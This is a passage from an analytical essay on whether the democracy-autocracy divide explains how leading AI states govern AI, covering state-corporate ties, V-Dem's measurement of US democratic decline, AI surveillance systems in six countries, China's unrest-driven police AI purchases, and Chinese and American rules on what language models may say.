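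In *Science Fiction Double Feature* (2026), the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compares that manifesto with Anthropic's *2028*. He thinks Palantir wants to reorganize society and its institutions, while Anthropic treats AI as an instrument in a contest between political systems. But Anthropic also depends on the state, because it wants Washington to protect its lead with export controls. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a company can share the government's main aim without wanting to merge with it.

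Karp's view has a democratic element that his critics often overlook. In his letter to investors when Palantir listed its shares in 2020, he argued that engineers should not decide how society is run, because they know no better than anyone else what justice requires. On this view, a software company serves a government that voters control. The argument depends on how much control voters have, and a company whose tools make the executive more powerful could help weaken that control.

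Francesca Bria, a professor at University College London, thinks the companies are already in charge. *The Authoritarian Stack* (Bria, 2025) maps 245 firms, funds and political actors, thousands of connections among them, and $45 billion in documented financial flows. Her main claim is that the state becomes dependent on the companies. Once an agency runs on Palantir's data systems, she argues, those systems determine what officials can see and decide. In her view, the companies no longer need to persuade voters because they have become the state's "operating system".

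The claim about dependence is plausible, and Feinberg's memo strengthens it, but some of Bria's evidence is weaker than she suggests. She says the Army agreement "handed control" of battlefield intelligence, homeland security and immigration systems to Palantir, but the agreement gives the Army and other Defense Department agencies an option to buy products. Immigration enforcement is covered by a separate contract with another department. A map of connections also cannot show which party gives the orders, since an older arms maker such as Lockheed Martin would have many connections too.

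An essay in Savage Minds contrasts America's "USA-State Inc.", in which the state serves multinational corporations, with China's "Party-State", in which the party directs capital, and concludes that democracy is expendable in both. One of its main American examples is New Albany, Ohio, where it claims that a property developer in effect became the city government. Local capture of this kind is weak evidence about who controls the Pentagon.

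Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is as alarmed as Bria, but he thinks the state is corrupting companies rather than the reverse. By his account, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to the White House in 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, and officials reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel. Nvidia and SpaceX reportedly came under similar pressure to work with Intel.

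### Who directs whom

The disagreement between Bria and Lincicome points to the main objection to the fusion theory, which is that governments can use similar instruments while different actors hold the power behind them.

| Part of fusion | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 1 percent stakes with board seats and content vetoes | A passive 9.9 percent of Intel, and a veto at U.S. Steel |
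| Procurement | Public bodies are the main customers for surveillance equipment | Fast-growing sales by Palantir, small agreements with frontier developers |
| Staff | Party members organize inside companies | Executives take government and military posts |
| Public functions | Payment apps enforce court rulings | Palantir helps ICE find migrants |

The row on staff shows the clearest difference. In China the party places its people inside companies, while in the United States people from companies move into government. This supports the view that the Chinese party directs firms and that American firms are gaining influence over the state. But Palantir protested as an ordinary seller would, and the golden share and Nvidia's boardroom show the White House giving orders. No single account of who is in charge fits all the American evidence, because companies have different relationships with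 Washington, some of which seem to depend on the president personally.

In China, the party can apply its rules to every large company, and a company that loses a dispute with it cannot appeal to an independent court. American companies can go to court and sell to other customers, and every four years they may get a different president. The same 10 percent stake would therefore give the Chinese government much more power over a company than it would give the American government.

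### The wartime precedent

Democracies have used all of these instruments before. In the 1930s the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, held stakes in about half of American banks, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. During the Second World War its subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, built and owned factories that private companies ran. General Motors' president, William Knudsen, became a lieutenant general and oversaw war production, a far higher post than anyone in Detachment 201 holds. The United States remained a democracy throughout, so these instruments alone do not make a country authoritarian.

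But wartime mobilization came with controls that are missing or weak today. Congress authorized the spending, and a Senate committee under Harry Truman investigated waste and profiteering. After the war the government sold most of the plants. Congress also approved the bank rescues of 2008. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which the Commerce Department cites as the basis for more than a dozen of its recent deals, does not expressly authorize the government to hold shares, and Congress has not set rules for what an administration may buy or when it must sell. Lincicome doubts that the government will sell, because private investors would then leave too.

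Supporters of the stakes can answer that competition with China is also an emergency, and that secure supplies of chips and minerals are worth some loss of market discipline. Securing those supplies is a reasonable aim, since a disruption to either could stop AI development. The comparison with war fits less well, because the rivalry has no obvious end, and arrangements justified by an emergency may last as long as the emergency does.

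### What fusion predicts

If fusion matters more than regime type, independent oversight should be weak wherever fusion is high, even in a democracy. The American deals give this some support. No public securities filings disclose the government's stakes in private companies such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, which Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm also backs. Fortune adds that federal budget rules, which Congress designed mostly for grants and loans, make the purchases hard to trace. In August 2026, long after the Pentagon had begun taking stakes, a defense bill that would explicitly authorize it to do so was still pending.

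However, Trump's party controlled both houses of Congress throughout this period, and legislators often go easy on a president from their own party. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will help to distinguish party loyalty from fusion. Democrats have already asked for documents on the MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals deals, and House committees called Huang for interviews. If the new majority can find out what the government owns and force changes, party loyalty was probably the larger cause. If it cannot, the case for fusion will be stronger. Nobody in China's legislature could run a comparable inquiry into the Communist Party's shareholdings.

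The theory also predicts that democracies and autocracies will adopt similar industrial policies for AI, with public money for chips, state shareholdings and military contracts for private developers. *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) describes a mechanism that does not require either country to admire the other. It is a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes to protect itself look threatening to the other. As the Chinese Communist Party tightened its hold on Chinese companies, foreign governments began to treat those companies as arms of the state and responded with investment screening and export controls, which gave Beijing more reason to tighten its hold.

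Rivalry could produce similar policies even if companies and governments remained separate, since rivals tend to copy what seems to work. Comparing the United States with China cannot show whether fusion or rivalry is responsible. That would require evidence from countries that subsidize AI but are not competing to lead it, and from democracies where the government and the main AI companies are not closely tied.

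## How far democracy has declined in the leading AI states

Party loyalty and fusion are rival explanations of why Congress stopped checking the president in 2025, but both assume that it did. Expert ratings are the main evidence for that and for the label V-Dem now gives the United States. Almost every organization that rates American democracy found a decline in 2025, but they disagree widely about its size.

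### How V-Dem turns judgments into scores

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with limits on the executive. To build it, V-Dem usually has five or more experts for each country and year answer questions such as how likely the legislature would be to investigate a president who broke the law, mostly on a scale from 0 to 4. According to Nord and colleagues, 61 percent of these experts were born in the country they rate or live there, and 77 percent have a doctorate.

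Experts use rating scales differently, so two experts looking at the same facts may give a 3 and a 2. V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how consistent each expert is. The model relies on experts who rate several countries and on short descriptions of invented countries that many experts rate. For each question it produces a best estimate and a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value and that widens when experts disagree.

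V-Dem then combines the answers into two intermediate scores. One is the Electoral Democracy Index, which covers Dahl's institutions. The other, the liberal component, is the average of legislative constraints, judicial constraints, and civil rights with equality before the law. The LDI follows from a formula:

LDI = 0.25 × *E* + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E* × *L*

Here *L* is the liberal component, and *E* is the electoral index raised to the power 1.585, which lowers middling scores (0.5 becomes 0.33). The product of the two gets half the weight, so a country needs both good elections and strong limits on the executive to score well. A country with 0.8 on both gets an LDI of 0.66. If its liberal component drops to 0.6, the LDI falls to 0.54, partly because its electoral score now adds less to the index.

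V-Dem sorts countries into four regime types by applying cut-offs to these scores and to a few separate ratings. When a country's confidence interval crosses a cut-off, V-Dem marks it as a grey-zone case. Twenty-one states are in the grey zone between democracy and autocracy. V-Dem classifies thirteen of them as democracies, including Kenya and Nigeria, and eight as autocracies, including Indonesia and Mexico. It also marks grey-zone cases between liberal and electoral democracy, and several of the leading AI states are close to that line.

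### The fall in the American score

The US score on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179. Nord and colleagues call the 2025 fall in the score the largest one-year drop in American history, in data that start in 1789. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one. Five of those drops resulted from military coups, and the sixth was in Tunisia, where the president seized power from the other branches.

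The score is back at its 1965 level, but for different reasons. In 1965 the main defect was that many Black Americans could not vote. Today suffrage is intact, and the losses are in other parts of the index:

| Part of the index | Before the fall | 2025 | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 | 0.61 | Liberal component |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 | 0.84 | Liberal component |
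| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 | Liberal component |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 | Electoral index |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 | Electoral index |
| Quality of elections | No change | No change | Electoral index |

The United States' scores in the first three rows averaged about 0.90 before the decline and 0.76 in 2025, below the 0.8 cut-off for a liberal democracy. If its score for legislative constraints had stayed at 0.86, the average would have been 0.84 and the country would have passed this part of the test. Coders' ratings of how far Congress oversees the executive fell from 3.2 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

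Congress explains the change of category better than it explains the size of the drop. Working backwards through the formula with these rounded numbers implies that the electoral index fell from roughly 0.87 to 0.73, which accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall in the LDI. Most of the electoral index's fall comes from freedom of expression, where coders saw more censorship and more harassment of journalists.

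V-Dem asks its coders about elections only in election years, so its election ratings didn't change in 2025 even though the electoral index fell. Those ratings are still based on the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair, and don't reflect the redrawing of House districts or the president's attempts to control how states run elections. The next dataset will include new ratings based on the 2026 midterms, which the opposition won. Any recovery in legislative constraints will take longer to appear, because the new Congress sits from January 2027 and will first affect the ratings for that year, which V-Dem would normally publish in 2028.

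The timing also helps to explain why V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, disagrees with its coding. He called the United States an electoral autocracy in February 2026, a month before the annual report he edited and co-wrote classified it as an electoral democracy. Lindberg was giving his own judgment, while the report's label comes from cut-offs that cannot be adjusted for one country. Under those rules, the United States would become an electoral autocracy if its electoral index, which is about 0.73, fell to 0.5 or lower, or if its elections received worse ratings. Lindberg may have been anticipating what 2026 would bring, but the data published so far do not support his label.

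Lindberg's comparison of speeds has better support. In an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), he said that Trump had achieved in one year what took Orbán about four, Vučić eight, and Erdoğan and Modi about ten. The total damage elsewhere is greater, though. Hungary's LDI fell by 0.45 under Orbán, about twice the American drop. The same article describes the United States as slipping toward a "democratic grey zone", V-Dem's name for the thirteen democracies that might be autocracies. The United States is not one of the thirteen.

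### The other states that matter for AI

V-Dem's classifications of nine other states that build, fund or host advanced AI, or supply what it needs, give a mixed picture:

| State | Type at the end of 2025 | In doubt? | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | Could be liberal | Down 0.22 since 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Could be liberal | Declining since 2020 |
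| Israel | Electoral democracy | Could be liberal | Lost liberal status in 2023 |
| France | Liberal democracy | Could be electoral | No episode of change |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | No | No episode of change |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | No | Recovering |
| India | Electoral autocracy | No | Down 0.31 since 2008 |
| China | Closed autocracy | No | Among the world's lowest scores |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | No | Among the world's lowest scores |
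| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | No | No episode of change |

The British decline comes largely from freedom of expression and the media, which V-Dem's coders rate at their lowest level in decades. South Korea's went the other way. President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law in December 2024, the attempt failed, and the country is now close to counting as a democratizer. (One sentence in the report by Nord and colleagues calls India an electoral democracy, but their own classification table, and the rest of their text, put it with the electoral autocracies.)

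Four of the ten states are too close to the line between liberal and electoral democracy for V-Dem to classify them with confidence. V-Dem rates France a liberal democracy and the United States an electoral democracy, but its data do not rule out the reverse. It can confidently classify all ten as either democracies or autocracies. The two-way division therefore sorts the leading AI states more reliably than V-Dem's four regime types do, though it may hide differences within each group.

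Among the leading AI states, V-Dem counts only the United States, the United Kingdom and India as being in an ongoing episode of democratic decline. Several others are stable and China has almost no room to fall, so the group as a whole is not becoming less democratic. The United States, which has the strongest AI companies, has declined faster than the others.

### What other measures find

*Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), by Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the United States 81 points out of 100 for 2025, down from 84 the year before. It still rates the country "Free", the highest of three categories. According to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026), the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of *The Economist*'s publisher, gave the United States 7.65 out of 10,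 a record low. The Unit has classed the country as a "flawed democracy" since 2016.

Bright Line Watch asks several hundred political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. According to the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025 and 53 that April, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. It then rose to 58 around the start of 2026 and 60 that July.

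| Measure | Earlier score | Later score | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | 24% |
| Freedom House | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | 4% |
| Bright Line Watch | 67 (November 2024) | 58 (December 2025 to January 2026) | 13% |

All three cover roughly the same year, yet V-Dem's score fell proportionally six times as much as Freedom House's. Part of the reason is that Freedom House adds up points from separate questions, so a weak legislature lowers the total by a few points without affecting the other answers. It gave the United States full marks for how it chose its president and legislators in 2024, and for the opposition's chance of winning power. It gave 2 out of 4 on whether elected officials determine policy, and even a zero would have lowered the total by only two more points. In V-Dem's formula, weaker limits on the president also reduce how much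 good elections add to the score.

Neither method is obviously right. Multiplying makes sense if an unchecked president can eventually undermine elections too, and adding makes sense if voters can still remove him. The midterms somewhat support the second view. The 24 percent figure depends on how the parts are combined, so it is not a measurement of how much democracy disappeared.

The experts' comparisons with other countries are perhaps easier to interpret. In July 2026 they rated the United States at 60, close to their recent ratings for Poland (63) and Mexico (60) and far below those for the United Kingdom (83) and Canada (88). They had earlier rated a hypothetical illiberal democracy at 47 and a hypothetical strong one at 93. When Bright Line Watch asked them to choose a description, 55 percent picked free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power, and 41 percent picked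 tilted elections with weak checks. The second description is close to competitive authoritarianism, so political scientists are also divided over that label. V-Dem classifies Mexico as an autocracy, though a doubtful case, and Poland as a democracy, so it is hard to tell from the experts' similar ratings where to draw the line.

The decline seems to have slowed in 2026. Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed 492 political scientists again from October 3 to 17, before the midterms, and according to its summary, ratings first stabilized and then partly recovered. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, is less encouraging. It rates government accountability and freedom of the media "serious concern", its worst grade, and five more categories, including elections, "under pressure". It rates only one category stable.

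These measures agree on the direction of change, but they are not independent. The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, an intergovernmental organization based in Stockholm, found seven statistically significant declines in the United States between 2020 and 2025, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Trump II Sends Democracy Worldwide Into a Tailspin* (2026). Six of the seven declining scores were at their lowest level since 1975. But the institute draws some of its data from V-Dem, which accounts for part of the agreement between the two. The other measures also rely on scholars and analysts who read much the same news.

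### Whether the experts are too gloomy

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2023), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng noted that most evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy comes from experts' judgments. They collected indicators that need little judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections and by what margins, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

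Little and Meng offered two explanations for the mismatch. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because the media and their colleagues talk so much about backsliding. Or rulers may have switched to subtler methods that leave election results unchanged and that only expert judgment would detect. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but thought the existing evidence did not establish it.

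V-Dem's statistical model cannot by itself distinguish a real decline in democracy from a change in coders' standards. It corrects for coders who are stricter than others, but if all coders became stricter in the same year, their ratings would drop together.

V-Dem's researchers, led by Carl Henrik Knutsen, replied in the same journal that supposedly objective indicators cover only a narrow part of democracy. An incumbent who harasses the press and packs the courts may still lose, as Orbán and Vučić did this year, and judging democracy by incumbent defeats would make their countries look healthy. The researchers also argued that choosing what to count takes judgment, and they reported little evidence that coders had grown harsher over time.

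The two sides disagree less about the global trend than the headlines suggest. Nord and colleagues find that, with every country counted equally, the world's average score on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2025 was 10 percent below its 2012 peak of 0.41. Weighted by population, the average was 30 percent below its 2003 peak, largely because of India and other big states. The four principal investigators who consider the cut-offs arbitrary, including Knutsen, defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions about global decline overstated, and they prefer to weight countries equally. A modest fall in the average country is much easier to reconcile with Little and Meng's findings than a collapse would be.

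Their objection has some merit for the United States too. Political scientists' predictions have been too pessimistic, and Bright Line Watch now corrects for their "record of excess pessimism" when it reports their forecasts. According to Langfitt, they widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of the midterm results, which did not happen. Their rating of American democracy also fell by 12 points between November 2024 and February 2025, only weeks into the new term, so some of the drop may have reflected fears about what would come.

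But much of what happened in 2025 can be counted without relying on expert judgment. Freedom House reports that Trump issued more than 220 executive orders that year, more than in his whole first term and more than any president since Jimmy Carter issued in four years. Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, according to Nord and colleagues. The House held 362 votes, its second-lowest total since 2001, and the speaker kept it out of session for 54 days. Trump dismissed the inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, at 17 or more agencies.

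These counts make it hard to attribute the fall in legislative constraints to mood alone, but they don't establish that 0.61 is the right number. Courts blocked many of the orders, and the Republican majority was so thin (218 to 213 at the end of the year) that the House would have struggled to pass much under any president. The American decline is well established, but its size is uncertain, and V-Dem's figure is probably best read as the high end of the estimates.

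### Weighting democracy by compute

V-Dem publishes averages weighted by population, territory and economic output. For AI, a more relevant weight is each state's share of the world's AI compute, which the calculation below uses to average LDI scores. The shares are invented, as is the score for all other states, a group that ranges from Japan and France to the Gulf monarchies. China's score of 0.04 is approximate. The shares are the same in both years, so only changes in LDI scores can affect the result.

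| | Invented share of compute | LDI 2023 | LDI 2025 | Share × LDI, 2023 | Share × LDI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.553 | 0.399 |
| China | 15% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| All other states | 15% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| World | 100% | | | 0.649 | 0.495 |

The average falls by 0.154, or 24 percent. The United States accounts for all of the fall because the example holds the other states' scores constant. If those scores had fallen by 0.05 on average, the United States would still account for 95 percent. Even if every other state's score, including China's, had dropped to zero, it would account for more than 60 percent.

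Changing the assumed shares of compute affects the average democracy score more than the conclusion that it has fallen. With 50 percent of compute in the United States, 30 percent in China and 20 percent elsewhere, the average falls 21 percent, from 0.527 to 0.417. V-Dem's world average, weighted by economic output, fell from a peak of 0.60 in 2000 to about 0.38 in 2025. In this example, compute is under more democratic government than the world economy is, but only because so much of it is in the United States, which makes the next US election matter more.

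The United States also remains far from China on the index. The gap between their scores narrowed by 29 percent, from 0.75 in 2023 to 0.53 in 2025, but the United States is still more than twice as far from China's score as from its own 2023 score. However, distances on an index are only a rough guide to whether two systems differ in kind.

The result also depends on whether countries are weighted by the chips located in them or by the chips their companies control. The data center that OpenAI and Oracle will operate in Abu Dhabi counts toward the United Arab Emirates by location and toward the United States by control. If five percentage points of the world's compute moved from the United States to a closed autocracy with an LDI of 0.10, the 2025 average by location would drop by another 0.02, about 15 percent as much as the American decline since 2023, even though no country had become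 less democratic.

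## Whether AI surveillance and censorship follow regime type

V-Dem's ratings cover how rulers gain power and what limits them. That leaves open whether democracies also use AI on their own people differently from autocracies, and much of the case for the two-way division depends on whether they do. The resemblance test and the change test can both help answer the question.

### Six systems compared

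Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, expected the features that make an AI system useful for repression to vary significantly between liberal democratic, hybrid and authoritarian regimes. They followed six systems through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. They used public material in English, including audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism. At each stage they looked for features that increased the state's power to coerce, weakened accountability, made safeguards symbolic, gave the state control of information, allowed repression before anyone had acted, or singled out minorities.

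| System | Country and type in the study | What it does | Enabling features recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety plate readers | United States, liberal democracy | Track cars for police, businesses and neighborhoods | Wide data integration, outdated databases, loopholes for private owners, weak compliance, inconsistent procedures |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Look for suspects in crowds | Wide data integration, repurposed administrative data, inconsistent procedures |
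| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Biased training data, encoded protected traits |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Marked people in Gaza as suspected militants | Link to lethal force, poor accuracy, over-reliance on automation, weak compliance, arbitrary indicators |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China, closed autocracy | Combines data on residents of Xinjiang for the police | Wide data integration, repurposed administrative data, arbitrary indicators, behavioral prediction, explicit ethnic classification |
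| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Recognizes faces in the Moscow metro | Wide data integration, repurposed administrative data, legal exemption for police |

No feature appears in all six systems. The most common, wide data integration, appears in four, including both democracies and autocracies. Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type does not fully explain the features, and that authoritarian practices can grow inside democracies.

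A rough version of the resemblance test counts the features on their list that each pair of systems shares. Two systems from democracies share 0.5 features on average, a system from a democracy and one from an autocracy share about 0.9, and the two autocratic systems share 2. The two-way division does badly on this test because the systems from democracies resemble each other less than they resemble the autocratic ones.

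But much of that result comes from comparing systems with different purposes. SlimmeCheck screened welfare applications, and Lavender selected military targets outside Israel's own population. Among the four systems that track people in public places, the American and British pair shares 2 features, as does the Chinese and Russian pair, while the mixed pairs average 1.5. In this smaller group, the division holds narrowly. Six systems are too few to settle the matter, as Sania and colleagues acknowledge, and counting features ignores how much harm each one does.

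The harm from surveillance varies widely. Moscow authorities introduced Sfera as a quick way to pay for metro rides, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests. They also arrested past protesters before major holidays, when no protest was planned. In Xinjiang, cameras that feed the IJOP run algorithms built to detect Uyghurs, and officials can record that someone has donated to a mosque. The software that selects people for detention uses simple rules, so mass detention there did not need advanced AI.

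American and British police have more limits, though some of them are weak. Officers who search Flock's data must give a reason, but investigators found that many of the reasons were too vague to audit. In Britain no law specifically regulates facial recognition, and auditors from the University of Essex found that officers had wide discretion to decide when using it was proportionate.

Democracies did better at stopping a system. Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. Its developers found during testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, and the city abandoned it after audits showed that it performed worse than the existing process. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, partly because of international pressure, and the other four systems are expanding. Outsiders worked with local officials to evaluate SlimmeCheck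 and the British vans. Information about oversight is scarcest for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems.

The strongest defense of the democracy-autocracy division accepts that democracies commit abuses but rests on their ability to correct them. Sania and colleagues deliberately postponed studying features that might restrain a system. Their evidence is therefore strong against the claim that democracies do not build tools suited to repression, but much weaker against the claim that democracies can get rid of those tools.

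### Where surveillance spreads

The best-known count of AI surveillance by country is Steven Feldstein's 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He found the technology in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51 percent of advanced democracies, 41 percent of both weaker democracies and electoral autocracies, and 37 percent of closed autocracies. Having the technology therefore did not distinguish autocracies from democracies. Wealth probably explains much of the pattern, since rich countries buy more of most technologies. Feldstein also did not separate lawful uses from abusive ones.

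The index is now mainly of historical interest. Feldstein extended it to 179 countries in 2022, and economists have since used his sources to study trade. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such bias in AI imports from the United States, or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. The facial recognition imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions, although a government already becoming more repressive would have its own reasons to buy the technology.

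This result supports a graded view of regime type. Weak democracies bought like autocracies, so separating strong democracies from all other states predicts the trade better than separating democracies from autocracies. PRIO describes a similar pattern in Asia, where Myanmar's junta wants Chinese-style monitoring and the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia have also sought facial recognition or "safe city" platforms. PRIO argues that these buyers share a wish for more control over their populations, and that ideology matters less.

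### Unrest and police purchases in China

Better evidence that surveillance AI helps an autocracy comes from inside China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and 28,023 public security contracts with AI firms. They tested whether police in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest.

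Their basic model is

AI purchases in prefecture *i* next quarter = *β* × unrest in *i* this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture effect removes permanent differences between prefectures, such as one having a larger police force, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect all of China at once. The controls account for differences in income, population and government revenue. *β* then measures how much more than usual a prefecture buys after more unrest than usual.

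They found that an increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. That means about 18 more episodes of unrest were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts, against a quarterly average of 1.7. Eighteen episodes is a large increase, since the average prefecture had 2.4 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then faded, which suggests police were mainly reacting to events.

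Something else could still cause both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest, to predict unrest. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather variables, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Predicted unrest was followed by an even larger increase in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method assumes that the weather affects police purchases only by affecting unrest. Bad weather can also damage a local economy, but the result held after controlling for local income and revenue, and weather alone did not predict purchases.

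Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. This supports Amodei's worry that AI reduces a ruler's need for human enforcers, although the police forces became smaller rather than automated.

Police purchases of AI seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that tends to bring people into the streets led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already accumulated more AI than elsewhere. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so general wealth or technical sophistication is unlikely to explain the difference.

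Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of its first contract from a police agency in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, some of them for commercial customers. Firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call this cycle an "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's demand for control produces more AI. They do not claim that China's stability or its AI industry depends mainly on this cycle.

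The study is good evidence that AI can entrench an autocracy, but it cannot show that regime type causes the buying, because every prefecture in it is under the same regime. Police in a democracy might also buy cameras after a riot. Repeating the design with American cities or Indian districts could show whether they do.

### Why autocracies do not simply gain

PRIO accepts that surveillance has made anonymous organizing much harder in China, but notes that recorded incidents of public dissent have kept rising. Unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water still give people reasons to protest despite censorship. The movement against COVID lockdowns in 2022 grew for months under heavy online censorship and ended with protesters openly criticizing the central leadership.

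These findings are compatible. Beraja and colleagues compared places with more and less police AI that faced similar shocks, so AI can prevent some protests even as growing grievances raise the national total. PRIO also suggests that visible surveillance and censorship reduce trust in the government, which could produce some of the discontent they are meant to contain. If so, a one-quarter drop in protest would overstate the long-run benefit to the regime.

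PRIO argues that the danger is greater in countries that are still becoming autocratic than in established autocracies. China spent decades building neighborhood committees and local police posts before it added AI, and most governments have nothing comparable, but they can now buy parts of such a system ready-made. If so, AI helps a hybrid regime that does not yet control its population more than a closed autocracy that already does. Sorting states into democracies and autocracies misses this difference.

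### What governments let models say

Regime type predicts censorship of AI models much better than it predicts ownership of surveillance cameras. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Under official technical guidance from 2024, a developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The developer must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so one that refused every question on a sensitive topic would fail.

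The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models and found that the Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter answers. In 2025, American government tests found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The American government has an interest in that result, but it is consistent with what Chinese rules require.

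In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favor. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system.

Both governments have used their power over companies to influence what models say about politics. The American order is less neutral than it sounds because it singles out one side's ideas. But it applies to the models federal agencies buy, while the Chinese rules apply to the models the public can use. An American company can sue, or it can turn down the contract and keep selling the same model to everyone else. Americans can still use a model that criticizes the president, but no Chinese developer can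 lawfully offer the public one that freely criticizes Xi Jinping.

The American order could still affect other customers, because developing separate versions of a model costs money and a company might adjust the version it sells to everyone in order to keep its federal customers. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since companies change their models often and for many reasons. China's control over its models is also incomplete, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

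This is a clear success for the two-way division, although V-Dem's ratings already count media censorship, which builds in part of the result.

### Hungary before and after Orbán

Hungary offers a way to test whether one surveillance power changes with the regime. The state set up a central facial recognition system in 2016 to find terrorists and international criminals. According to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026), the system builds profiles from identity cards, driving licenses, passports, and migration and criminal records, so most Hungarians are in it.

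In March 2025 Orbán's parliament took a week to pass a law aimed at Budapest Pride, the annual LGBTQ march. It banned assemblies that display content forbidden by a 2021 "child protection" law and made attending one a petty offense. From April 15, 2025, it also let police use automated facial recognition for any petty offense. Police could previously use it only for crimes and for petty offenses punishable by detention, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026). The change therefore also covers offenses that have nothing to do with protest.

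More than 100,000 people marched in June 2025 anyway. ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* (2026) reports that people saw facial recognition vans at Pride events in both Budapest and Pécs. The police opened no cases against participants in the Budapest march, but prosecutors charged the city's mayor and the organizer in Pécs. Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU) told Qubit that the cameras had already shown people that they could later be identified for attending. A power that officials barely use can still deter people, so counting prosecutions would miss much of its effect.

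Hungarian courts did not stop any of this. The Kúria, the country's supreme court, upheld police bans on LGBTQ assemblies, including the Pécs march, which also commemorated Holocaust victims. The first major legal defeat came in April 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the 2021 law violated EU law.

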